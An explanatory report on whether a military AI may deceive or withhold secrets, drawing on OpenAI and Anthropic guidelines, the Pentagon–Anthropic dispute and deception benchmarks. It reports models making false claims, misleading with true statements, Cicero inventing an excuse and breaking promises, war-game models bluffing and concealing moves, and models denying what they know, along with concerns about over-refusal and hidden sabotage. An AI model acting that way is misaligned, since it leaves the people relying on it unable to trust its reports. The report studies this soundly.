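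The airline's agent is a mild opponent, and the user would gain from deceiving him, but OpenAI still doesn't treat "by any means" as permission to lie. By the same reasoning, if the captured robot had been told to protect the movement order by any means, it could refuse to answer but could not lie to send the patrol south. The example doesn't settle what the model should do if the user explicitly orders the lie.

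The Model Spec also allows OpenAI to withhold information from its own customers. OpenAI may add system messages that developers don't know about. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a hidden chain of thought. OpenAI shows users and developers at most a summary of it, partly because it may contain unsuitable material and partly for competitive reasons. A battalion commander who asked why the robot took a certain road might therefore be unable to see the full reasoning, even though he is entitled to every military secret involved.

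The new version does call for models to be open with the people who oversee them. According to Mowshowitz, the model should support human correction and shutdown, make its actions easy to follow, and report any sign that it is misaligned or that someone has compromised its oversight. OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully meet these goals, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

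### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets a stricter standard. Claude "should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with". This rule covers white lies and true statements chosen to mislead. Anthropic does not make it one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but treats it as close to one.

Claude may still decline to share information, including a business customer's instructions, and a customer can have it speak under another name. But it may not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It can refuse to discuss confidential instructions, but denying that they exist would be a lie. When honesty and confidentiality conflict, Claude should openly decline to answer.

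"Anyone it interacts with" would include the enemy officer. If he asks where the battalion is, Claude could say "I can't discuss that". It could not lie by saying "The battalion is south of the river", or mislead him with a true statement such as "My last delivery was south of the river". The law of war allows all three answers, so a robot that strictly followed the constitution would be more honest with its captors than the law requires any soldier to be.

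Anthropic's honesty rule covers only what Claude sincerely asserts, not fiction, role-play or persuasive essays that a user has asked for. A staff officer who asks Claude to draft a false convoy schedule knows it is false, so Claude isn't lying to him. Whether Claude should help depends on Anthropic's rules about harm. Drafting the schedule for a planner could therefore be acceptable even though the robot would be forbidden to present it to the patrol as true.

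### Do these documents apply to government models?

Anthropic wrote its constitution for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and acknowledges that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit" it. One specialized model is Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for classified US networks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, writes that it handled classified material better than the ordinary Claude but still refused some requests. Separate programs also monitored what people asked it and could block a request or mark it for later review. He drew on public and private sources because the contract is confidential. This information doesn't establish which honesty rules Anthropic kept for Claude Gov.

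OpenAI's position is less clear. The 2025 Model Spec covers the models behind OpenAI's products, including those developers use through its programming interface, but the scope statement doesn't mention models customised for a government. OpenAI does commit to some principles "across all deployments". Its models should never facilitate war crimes, mass surveillance or the creation of weapons of mass destruction, among other severe harms, and humans should stay in control. These red lines, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in October 2026, limit what people may use a model for but don't include a general ban on lying to an enemy.

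OpenAI makes further promises only for products it sells directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. One is that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. OpenAI encourages developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. The civilian who asks the supply robot whether there are soldiers ahead needs that kind of information, but the robot is not a consumer product.

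OpenAI has also described its terms for running models on the Pentagon's classified network. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, the company keeps control of its safety measures and supplies no models without safety training. It ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. Again, none of these limits concerns truthfulness.

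The models run only on remote servers, and OpenAI said it would not put them on edge devices, which run a model on their own hardware. Under these terms, a robot could use a model only while it had a radio link. If the robot were captured, its captors would not find the model inside it, but they could still question the robot until someone cut the link.

### Public rules and their exceptions

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is the broadest AI law in force, but it doesn't apply to systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the use, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. If the army lent the supply robot to a relief agency to carry food after a flood, the Act would apply to that use. The Act also applies to products sold for both civilian and military purposes.

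The Act requires providers of the systems it covers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake generally has to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. None of these rules apply to an army that fakes a colonel's voice to misdirect an enemy patrol, if it uses the system only for military purposes.

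Even if the civilian rules applied, they would not make the robot reveal where the battalion is. Their disclosure duties concern whether a voice or picture is artificial, and they leave companies free to keep secrets. The exemption matters most to the civilian on the road, because if a military robot falsely tells him the way is clear, the AI Act does not protect him. He has to rely on the law of war, including the duty of constant care.

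British researchers proposed a more direct rule in 2010, when two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought experts together to draft five principles for robotics. Under the fourth, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and their machine nature should be transparent. The experts were thinking of products such as robot pets that appear to have feelings, which might lead a lonely owner to trust them too much or spend money on them.

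The principles aren't law, and the one on deception fits the battlefield poorly. An enemy officer who has seized a robot is hardly a vulnerable user, and he already knows it is a machine. The frightened civilian is more plausibly vulnerable, though he isn't really a user either. The drafters did consider the military in the first principle, where they wrote that robots should not be designed solely or primarily to kill or harm humans "except in the interests of national security". The principle on deception has no such exception, so someone could read it as binding on military robots, but the drafters probably never considered a robot that has to mislead an enemy.

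Standard 7001-2021 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards, covers the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. Whoever specifies a system can choose a level for each group. For investigators, the levels depend on how well the system records what it sensed and did, much as a flight recorder does.

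This suits the supply robot better than a single rule about honesty. An army could specify a high level for its commander and for the investigator of the shelled farm, and a low one for passers-by. But the standard is voluntary and leaves the choice of level open, so an army could choose zero for everyone. It also measures how much people can find out about a system, not whether the system's answers are true. A robot that lied to the patrol could still score well with investigators if it recorded every lie.

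### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought Anthropic in court over who sets the limits on a military model. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had all agreed in 2025 to build military prototypes of their models. In December 2025 the Pentagon also opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff commercial models for unclassified work. It started with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join it.

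In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the later court opinion. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop these limits, and it refused. On 3 March he formally found that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

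Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures provisionally in March and permanently on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that the measures were "illegal and baseless" and that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it. She also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to its models once they were running in national security systems.

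On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, which in the majority's view requires no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after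 deployment, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for the department, but other federal agencies can still use Claude.

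Neither case was about a model lying. The refusals were open, so the researchers knew they had no answer and could complain. The department's deeper fear was that a supplier might build a model to fail at a task without warning. That failure would be much harder to detect, and if the model also concealed it, the model would be deceiving its own principal. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, but an army would have reason to test any company's model for hidden failures.

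### "Minimal refusal rates"

The argument over refusals extended to OpenAI in September, when Biddle published contract papers The Intercept had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. One document included a request for models with "minimal refusal rates", and another, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the version containing that phrase. OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the wording "does not appear in our executed contract".

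The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then a few hours later told the outlet to disregard that confirmation while the Pentagon investigated. A Pentagon representative has since said that the phrase is in no active contract, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. The papers show that the Pentagon wanted the wording, but not that OpenAI accepted it. Outsiders can't check either account without the full signed contract.

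They don't specify which requests the model should stop refusing either, as Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* points out. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told reporters that the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. It might also have meant only that a military buyer wanted a version that would help choose targets for a strike, which OpenAI's public chatbot refuses to do.

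Press reports about "refusals" confuse refusing a task with withholding information. A model refuses a task when it won't do something its user wants done, such as plan a strike. It withholds information when it keeps a secret from someone who isn't entitled to it. An army may want its models to refuse far fewer tasks and still need them to withhold information every day. The supply robot should obey its commander's lawful orders, but it shouldn't tell a curious soldier when the battalion will leave.

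A single refusal rate doesn't distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Suppose the robot gets 100 requests in a week, 90 from people entitled to an answer and 10 from people who aren't. If it behaves perfectly, it refuses 10% of them. If an engineer reduced that figure to zero, the robot would give the movement order to anyone who asked. A better contract would set one target for wrongly refusing entitled people and another for wrongly answering unauthorised people. It would also have to prohibit false answers, because a robot could otherwise meet both targets by giving the 10 unauthorised people false information.

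### What remains secret about classified models

Neither the original Anthropic contract nor the complete OpenAI contract is public, and the OpenAI documents the government released are heavily redacted. Outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's own description of its safeguards whether a developer's instructions on a classified network may override the model's honesty rules, or who counts as the developer there.

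The public also doesn't know how these models should treat the people who question the supply robot. Anthropic hasn't published a constitution for Claude Gov that would show whether the model may mislead an enemy. The published terms don't make clear whether a classified model may tell an uncleared soldier that a file doesn't exist, or only that it can't discuss the file. They also don't make clear whether the model must give an investigator with the right clearance a full and true account of what it told everyone else.

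## Can today's language models keep a secret without lying?

Today's language models can sometimes keep a secret without lying, but not reliably. In a recent test, a strict confidentiality instruction stopped almost every model from revealing a secret in conversation. But when colleagues pressed for a reason, most of the models misled them instead of declining to answer. Other researchers got secrets out of models indirectly after direct questions failed.

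A model that holds a secret can leak it, decline to discuss it, or protect it by saying something false. If the supply robot spoke through such a model, only declining would keep the battalion's position safe and also meet the default honesty rules of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some experiments count only leaks and others only lies, so a model can score well on the first kind by lying and on the second by leaking.

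### Pressed for a reason

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) measures leaks and deception together in a simulated company where AI agents read their employees' private messages and divide up the work. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, privately refuse to work with their colleague Bob because he has repeatedly harassed them, but one of them has to. Nobody tells the agents to lie, but another agent, which chairs the discussion, keeps asking for "the actual obstacle".

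Taraz and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose written reasoning researchers can read. Each model played ten rounds, for a total of 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. They instructed each agent not to reveal, or even hint at, anything its employee had shared privately.

Of the 140 agents, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, such as saying that Alice was well prepared for the other job. Another 66 misled their colleagues using only true statements, by offering a valid consideration that wasn't their actual reason. The remaining 28 did not deceive anyone, and most of them declined to explain. Separately, 41 of the 135 revealed that they wanted to avoid Bob, and some of those also misled people about it.

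The researchers then varied the confidentiality instruction.

| Instruction | Revealed the secret | Made a false claim | Misled with true statements only | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Do not reveal or hint | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

False claims rose by seven or eight percentage points when agents were told to conceal information, a difference that chance could produce among 140 agents. The share of agents that did not deceive fell by almost half, which is much less likely to be due to chance. An order to conceal therefore probably makes deception more likely, although in this test it prevented many more leaks than it added false claims.

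Telling the agents never to lie did not stop them from lying or misleading. Taraz and colleagues added that rule to the strongest secrecy instruction for five of the models. With or without it, 28 to 30 of 100 agents made false claims, and 34 to 38 misled with true statements. With the rule, however, the number of agents that made a false claim without first acknowledging in their written reasoning that it was false rose from 9 to 16.

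Agents that acknowledged a claim was false usually made it anyway. In the main experiment, 20 agents wrote in their reasoning that a claim was false before they made it, and 18 of them then dismissed the doubt with further arguments. One concluded that its claim was "not a lie". An investigator therefore couldn't rely on the supply robot's written reasoning to show whether it had lied.

Taraz and colleagues also tested two commercial models whose full reasoning they could not see. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 4 of 20 cases and misled with true statements in 11, but it rarely revealed the secret. GPT-5.6 Sol made false claims in 2 of 20 cases and did not deceive at all in 11, but it revealed the secret more often.

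GPT-5.6 Sol was less honest when the researchers offered it an excuse. A colleague asked Alice for a meeting at the only time Bob was free. In 8 of 10 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's agent presented this meeting as a fixed commitment that kept Alice from working with Bob. When Alice had no reason to avoid Bob, agents usually asked to move the meeting. This test used the strong secrecy instruction, which may explain part of the change. Even so, a model that declines honestly in one situation may mislead people in another.

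### Captured agents under questioning

*Stinging the Swarm* (2026) comes closer to the case of the captured robot. It describes a decoy industrial control system that traps attacking AI agents so that defenders can learn who sent them and why. In a preliminary study with a sample of 360, the researchers questioned captured agents operating under one of four kinds of instructions, including a cover story to recite and an explicit order to say nothing.

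Only the agents with a cover story revealed real information when asked directly. But when the researchers framed the same questions as routine work on the equipment, agents of every kind gave information away, at rates ranging from 48% for those with "paranoid" instructions to 98% for those with a cover story.

These agents gave away their identity and instructions, not troop positions, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who wants to protect the supply robot with a cover story, because the agents told to recite one leaked the most under both methods. Ordering agents to stay silent worked in conversation, but a robot also has maintenance ports, forms and a route planner, which its designers would have to protect separately.

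*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) tested whether models could guard a secret held in their instructions. The figure in the title is the share of models that leaked, not the share of conversations in which a leak occurred. In some replies, one model, MiMo, left out only the item that overlapped with its secret and explained why, which revealed which item mattered. The 2023 question-answering prototype made the same mistake.

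A model can also reveal a secret in writing that is supposed to be about something else. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models that had to hide a word didn't use it, but their choice of topics and descriptions gave away its meaning. Telling them to try harder reversed the leak instead of removing it, presumably because their avoidance of the subject was also a clue. Giving the models decoy words helped somewhat. A robot that wrote daily road reports might likewise say a little too much about the northern wood, or conspicuously never mention it.

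A robot could pass all these tests by saying nothing useful to anyone, so *SNEAK* (2026) scores models on usefulness as well as secrecy. A model that knows a secret word sends a message about it. An ally who also knows the word has to recognise which message came from someone who knew it, while an outsider tries to guess the word from the messages. The model does well when the ally succeeds and the outsider fails. The supply robot has the same task when friendly drivers and an enemy patrol can hear the same radio channel.

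### Pressure to contradict a known fact

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known test of lying in language models, designed to distinguish lies from honest mistakes. The researchers ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat consistent answers as its belief. They also put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide. If its statement in that situation contradicts its belief, they count it as a lie.

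The study tested 30 models on 1,500 of these examples. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Honest | Evasive or no clear belief | Lied | Lied at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 26% | 27% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22% | 50% | 28% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 34% | 45% | 63% |
| Grok 2 | 14% | 23% | 63% | 71% |

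Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more often. Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty depends on how developers train a model and does not simply come with greater ability.

Later results support this, because newer models differ widely in how often they lie. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard of 19 September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning lied in about 5% of cases, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 44%, and Llama 4 Maverick in half. The best score in a later edition, Scale Labs' *MASK*, corresponds to a lie rate of just under 4%. In another 2025 experiment with the same framework, about 83% yielded to pressure, with large differences between model families, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

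A high score on MASK does not show that a model can keep a secret. In 27% of the leaderboard's examples, the instructions privately give the model some facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story, much like a robot that knows where the battalion is and has a cover story. The robot could keep its secret by being evasive, which the leaderboard counts as honest. But the leaderboard gives the same credit to a model that reveals the facts, so a robot that told every enemy officer the truth could score 100%.

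MASK also scores some text that a model writes for other people to use, so it might count a false convoy schedule as a lie even if a staff officer had asked the model to write a false one. The lie rates therefore combine a model's willingness to deceive the person it is talking to with its willingness to help that person deceive someone else.

### When the assigned goal rewards a lie

In *AI-LieDar*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave models a goal that was hard to achieve honestly, such as selling a car with known faults. A second model played a customer who asked about the faults. The researchers ran 2,160 conversations with six models, all from before 2025.

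Su and colleagues report that every model was truthful less than half the time, counting an answer as truthful only if it revealed all the relevant information. They class omissions and vague answers as "partial lies", though much of this is withholding in the sense used here. GPT-4o was fully truthful in 41% of conversations, left things out or answered vaguely in 53%, and stated a falsehood in only 6%. Llama 3 70B stated a falsehood in 30%.

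The supply robot should withhold information when an enemy officer asks about the battalion, even though it would be wrong to withhold information from a customer who asks about faulty brakes. GPT-4o avoided outright falsehood in 94% of conversations, although some of its vague answers may have been meant to mislead.

The researchers also changed the instructions in the scenarios where the agent stood to gain something. When they added a line telling the agent that the other person didn't know the damaging fact, GPT-4o, an older model, was fully truthful in 38% of conversations, down from 48%. Its rate of falsehood rose only from 12% to 13%, so the line mostly led it to withhold information. A direct instruction to give false information raised that rate by about 40 percentage points.

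An instruction to be truthful also raised GPT-4o's rate of full truthfulness by about 40 points, though it did not end deception. The result may differ from that of the newer agents in *Trilemma* because Su and colleagues told their agents to put honesty first, which the agents could do by disclosing everything, while Alice's agents also had to keep a secret.

### Models trained to deny what they know

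Developers can also train a model to keep a secret instead of instructing it to. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a hidden fact while refusing to reveal it. One gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed a coded instruction that it would not disclose. The third gave advice suited to the user's gender but lied by denying that it knew the gender.

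The researchers then told a smaller model, the auditor, what kind of secret to look for and had it guess each one. Direct questions mostly produced refusals or denials. But when the auditor could control part of the text that the model being audited was continuing, it found the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The gender result is less impressive because random guessing would be right half the time, but the coded instruction was much harder to guess. The same methods worked less well on the secret word.

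The auditors also examined the models' internal signals, which sometimes clearly indicated the user's gender even while the model denied knowing it. Reading these signals helped the auditors, but less than controlling the text did. Adding random noise to the signals achieved little.

Cywiński and colleagues want such methods so that developers can find out what their own models are hiding. A captor could use them too, because someone who has seized a robot with the model on board can control the start of the model's reply and see its internal signals. Someone who questions a model through a company's public service may be unable to do either. The models tested were versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, with simple secrets, so the rates may not hold for newer systems.

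Some developers already censor their language models, so researchers can study secretive models without training their own. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses such models to test ways of drawing out hidden knowledge. One of its scoring criteria is whether an answer is accurate, unbiased and not evasive. A lie and a complete refusal both fail, so this score can't show whether a model kept its secret by lying or by refusing.

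### Hiding future plans in Diplomacy

A robot that knows when the battalion will move has to keep a plan secret as well as a fact. Researchers have studied this with the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) explains that a player wins by capturing 18 of the 34 supply centres. Players negotiate in private and then submit their moves in secret, so they have to decide whose promises to believe.

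In a 2022 *Science* paper, Meta's researchers described Cicero, an AI that played the game Diplomacy at a strong human level. Before Cicero sent a message, a planning program predicted what the other players would do, then chose Cicero's moves and the moves it would encourage the recipient to make. A language model then wrote messages to fit this plan. Other programs discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or were likely to hurt Cicero's position, for example by warning a player of an attack.

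Cicero's designers tried to keep it honest by tying its messages to moves it planned to make and by using examples in which human players had done what they said they would. But Cicero revised its plans throughout the game, and nothing bound it to earlier promises. It could promise peace when its plan was peaceful, then attack after its next calculation.

Critics found that Cicero did worse than change its plans. *AI Deception* (2023) argues that honest players mean their commitments when they make them and then keep them, and it reports from the game records that Cicero failed to do either. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to attack England, then promised England protection, and then told Germany that England was ready to be attacked. In another game, it attacked Russia despite their agreement.

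Cicero also lied about matters outside the game. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, a human player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The designers' honesty method covered what Cicero said about its moves, so it did not guard against lies like this. A military robot whose honesty controls covered only what it said about troop positions could likewise invent a reason for arriving late.

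Newer general-purpose models also break promises in Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept promises of defence and neutrality more often, perhaps because those were easier to keep. But a broken promise is a lie only if the player never meant to keep it, and these figures don't separate lies from changes of plan or mistakes.

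*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) used simpler games in which models publicly announced a move before making it. GPT-5 made a different move from the one it had announced in 64% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 55% to 58%, depending on group size. Some of these false announcements hurt no one. In groups of three, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained at the group's expense in 13% of cases and gained without making the group worse off in 25%.

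In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models play a war game in which each can see only part of the map and can build nuclear weapons. The instructions gave the rules and did not tell the models to deceive. About 28% of the final messages from losing models contained threats or boasts that the researchers classed as bluffs, and the share was close to half for DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo 2.5 Pro.

The models also concealed what they were doing. Some sent calm messages, or none, while they prepared or used their weapons. When they built tanks, which the opponent could often see anyway, they announced it 41% of the time, sent no message 5% of the time, and presumably wrote about something else the rest of the time. Messages were optional, so a model may have sent nothing by oversight, and silence alone doesn't show that it was hiding anything.

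### What this means for the supply robot

None of these experiments used a military robot or real troop positions, and Taraz and colleagues warn that their rates may not carry over to other situations. Their results still give a rough starting point. With the strongest secrecy instruction, 2 of 140 agents (1.4%) revealed the secret, though with so few leaks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

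An enemy officer who has captured the robot can restart it and try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, he would have about an even chance of learning the battalion's position within 50 attempts. Repeating the same question is probably less effective. In MASK, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, it would have lied at least once in ten tries about 95% of the time, but it did so only 42% of the time because its lies were concentrated in certain questions. But the officer can keep changing his questions until one works, or use the indirect methods that succeeded at least 48% of the time in *Stinging the Swarm*.

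Whether the robot would also lie depends partly on what it would lose by refusing. Alice's agents needed a reason their colleagues would accept, or they might have had to work with Bob. The supply robot does not have to give the enemy officer a reason and loses nothing by saying "I can't discuss that".

A friendly driver may be harder to refuse than a captor. Suppose the robot tells him to keep off the northern road, without saying that his lorry might draw attention to the battalion. If he asks why, the robot could falsely say that a bridge is down. This is much closer to the situation in *Trilemma*, where 69% of agents under the strongest secrecy instruction misled their colleagues in some way. An army that orders a robot to keep a secret should therefore test how the robot treats its own side as well as a captor.

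Engineers could also keep the movement order out of the language model. The navigation software needs the destination, but the model does not. The model could then neither leak the position directly nor lie to protect it, though an officer might still work it out from the robot's arrival times.

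## Whom may a military system not deceive?

A military system may withhold secrets from people on its own side who don't need to know them, but US deception doctrine doesn't authorise it to deceive anyone on that side. The doctrine expressly protects Congress, the American public and the US news media. Commanders, operators and investigators are protected less explicitly, mostly by rules on approval, human control and record-keeping. Those rules would fail if a machine lied to the people who apply them.

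### The commander

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4* (2017), the joint force commander approves a deception's objective, story and plan, and seeks further approval for certain methods. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-13.4* requires approval from two echelons above the command that proposes the plan. If the battalion's staff want the supply robot to tell captors that the battalion is south of the river, the division, two echelons up, has to agree.

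The Army centralises the planning of deception so that everyone involved presents the same story. For example, a division might be using a dummy convoy to draw the enemy north, and a robot that tricked an enemy patrol into going south would spoil the plan. The robot might also send the patrol towards a friendly unit that was not in the robot's data.

Getting approval takes time, and an enemy officer with a captured robot wants an answer in seconds. When the U.S. Army released the manual, it acknowledged a tension: deception needs high-level authority, but doctrine is meant to give soldiers at lower levels the knowledge to act. The manual allows units to carry out a deception on their own if they keep to a single approved plan. The robot could therefore carry a story the division had approved in advance. If the officer asked about something the story didn't cover, the robot would have to refuse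 to answer, because inventing an answer would be new planning.

The commander also needs to know what the robot told the enemy. Commanders decide whether to continue, change or end a deception based on how the enemy reacts. If the robot's lie sends an enemy patrol south and the commander doesn't know about the lie, he may mistake the move for the start of an attack. The robot can leave routine details out of its report, but it must report what it told the enemy.

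Commanders don't always get the whole truth from their own superiors. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, only a few people need access to an entire deception plan, and others need only parts of it. A division could order a battalion to make a night move as a feint without telling its commander that the real attack will happen elsewhere. He might well draw the wrong conclusion. But the division's officers decide what to withhold, and their decision doesn't permit the battalion's own robot to give him false reports.

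### The operator

The operator is the soldier who supervises the robot. She may not need to know when the battalion will leave the wood, but she needs to know whether the robot is working and following her instructions.

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for combat and non-combat uses of AI. Traceability calls for relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and for methods, data sources and documentation that people can audit. Governability calls for systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate if the systems behave in unintended ways. The principles don't mention lying, but they depend on true reports, because an operator whose screen falsely shows normal behaviour has no reason to deactivate the system.

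The department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems is more specific. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A false status report would defeat the feedback requirement. The directive covers only weapons, so the operator of an unarmed supply robot has to rely on the general principles.

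NATO adopted similar principles in 2021, including traceability and governability, and the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. These texts mainly set goals for designers and buyers. An army that wanted an enforceable rule would have to write one into the robot's specification, for example "the robot never gives its operator a false report of its position, health or current task".

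Such a rule would still allow some withholding. The robot could report minor faults to the mechanics and keep them off the operator's screen, as long as she knew the screen listed only serious ones. If she believed it listed everything, an empty screen would mislead her.

### An allied unit

Allies fighting a war together often keep secrets from each other. In a multinational operation, a foreign disclosure officer helps the commander decide which partners may see information about a deception, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff remind commanders to consider what those partners need to know. US commanders serving in an alliance follow the alliance's doctrine if the United States has ratified it. NATO doctrine treats operations security and deception as separate activities, so permission to withhold a plan from an ally does not imply permission to give that ally a false one.

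An ally can still be deceived by accident. Suppose an allied artillery unit overhears the robot tell the patrol that the battalion is south of the river. The gunners now believe that anyone in the northern wood is an enemy. A plan that allies can understand but enemies can't, like the one for the truck with barcoded packages, would help only if the gunners had the information needed to understand it.

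The Army's manual requires planners to prepare for the enemy discovering a deception early and, if that happens, to quickly notify any forces it may affect. But the gunners are in danger even if the enemy never discovers the lie. A safer method is to tell them beforehand not to fire into the wood, without giving a reason. The gunners, and anyone who intercepts the order, may guess that something is there, but nobody has told the gunners anything false.

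### Congress, the press and the public

US doctrine is most explicit about domestic audiences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid military deception that "explicitly or implicitly" targets, misleads or attempts to influence Congress, the US public or the US news media. The U.S. Army, citing the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, forbids intentionally misleading the same audiences and adds open-source publications (anything generally available to the public) to the list. The Federation of American Scientists (2019), a research group that follows government secrecy, quotes a version of the ban that also protects the US Government and requires legal staff to review all deception activities.

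That review is meant to "eliminate, minimize, or mitigate" the chance of influencing these audiences, which suggests that some effect on them may be unavoidable. The Army's manual lists domestic news media among the conduits through which information reaches an enemy decision-maker. One way to reconcile this with the ban is to let planners consider what the enemy sees on American television but forbid them to plant anything false there. Planners would be misleading a reporter on purpose if they parked a canvas convoy beside the road so that he would film it, but not if he happened to film it.

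The ban makes it risky to give a cover story to a robot that anyone can talk to. If an American reporter travelling with the troops asks where the battalion is, the robot is allowed to decline to answer, but not to tell him the cover story the division approved for the enemy. But an enemy officer could pose as a reporter, and the robot may have no way to check. Unless it can tell the two apart, refusing to answer is the only response that neither helps the enemy nor breaks the ban.

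The Pentagon may withhold information from the public, Congress and the press, within limits. Its policy is to give them timely and accurate information about national security, but much of that information is classified. It can decline to answer a reporter's question and answer the same question for members of Congress in a closed briefing, so secrecy doesn't require giving either a false answer.

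The domestic ban protects Americans much more than foreigners. *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024) notes that the Marines' new doctrine repeats the domestic prohibitions. The paper also recounts a Reuters investigation that found the Pentagon had secretly used fake social media accounts in the Philippines during the COVID-19 pandemic to discredit Chinese vaccines. A Pentagon spokesperson did not deny the operation. Reuters found no evidence that it also targeted Americans, so the operation may have complied with the ban while deceiving the public of a treaty ally.

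### The investigator

An investigator asking why shells hit a farm needs the robot's true records, including a record of any false information it gave. If she works for the US Government, the version of the ban quoted by the Federation of American Scientists forbids deliberately deceiving her. Officials can still withhold records that she isn't cleared to see or that are unrelated to the shelling.

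Under the U.S. Army's manual, a plan for ending a deception may include a cover story in case "questions arise about the role of deception in a particular operation". The manual doesn't specify who might ask, which could be an enemy intelligence officer, the investigator or a reporter. Given the domestic ban, the passage can permit giving the cover story only to the enemy officer. A robot told only to give the cover story to anyone who asked about the deception would give it to all three.

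### Why the robot needs a truthful log

An investigator can use a robot's messages as evidence of the information it had only if the robot always tells others the truth. If a robot that is allowed to lie told someone that the battalion was south of the river, it may have been deceiving him or using an outdated map, and the message alone doesn't show which. The investigator also needs a record of what the robot's files contained at the time.

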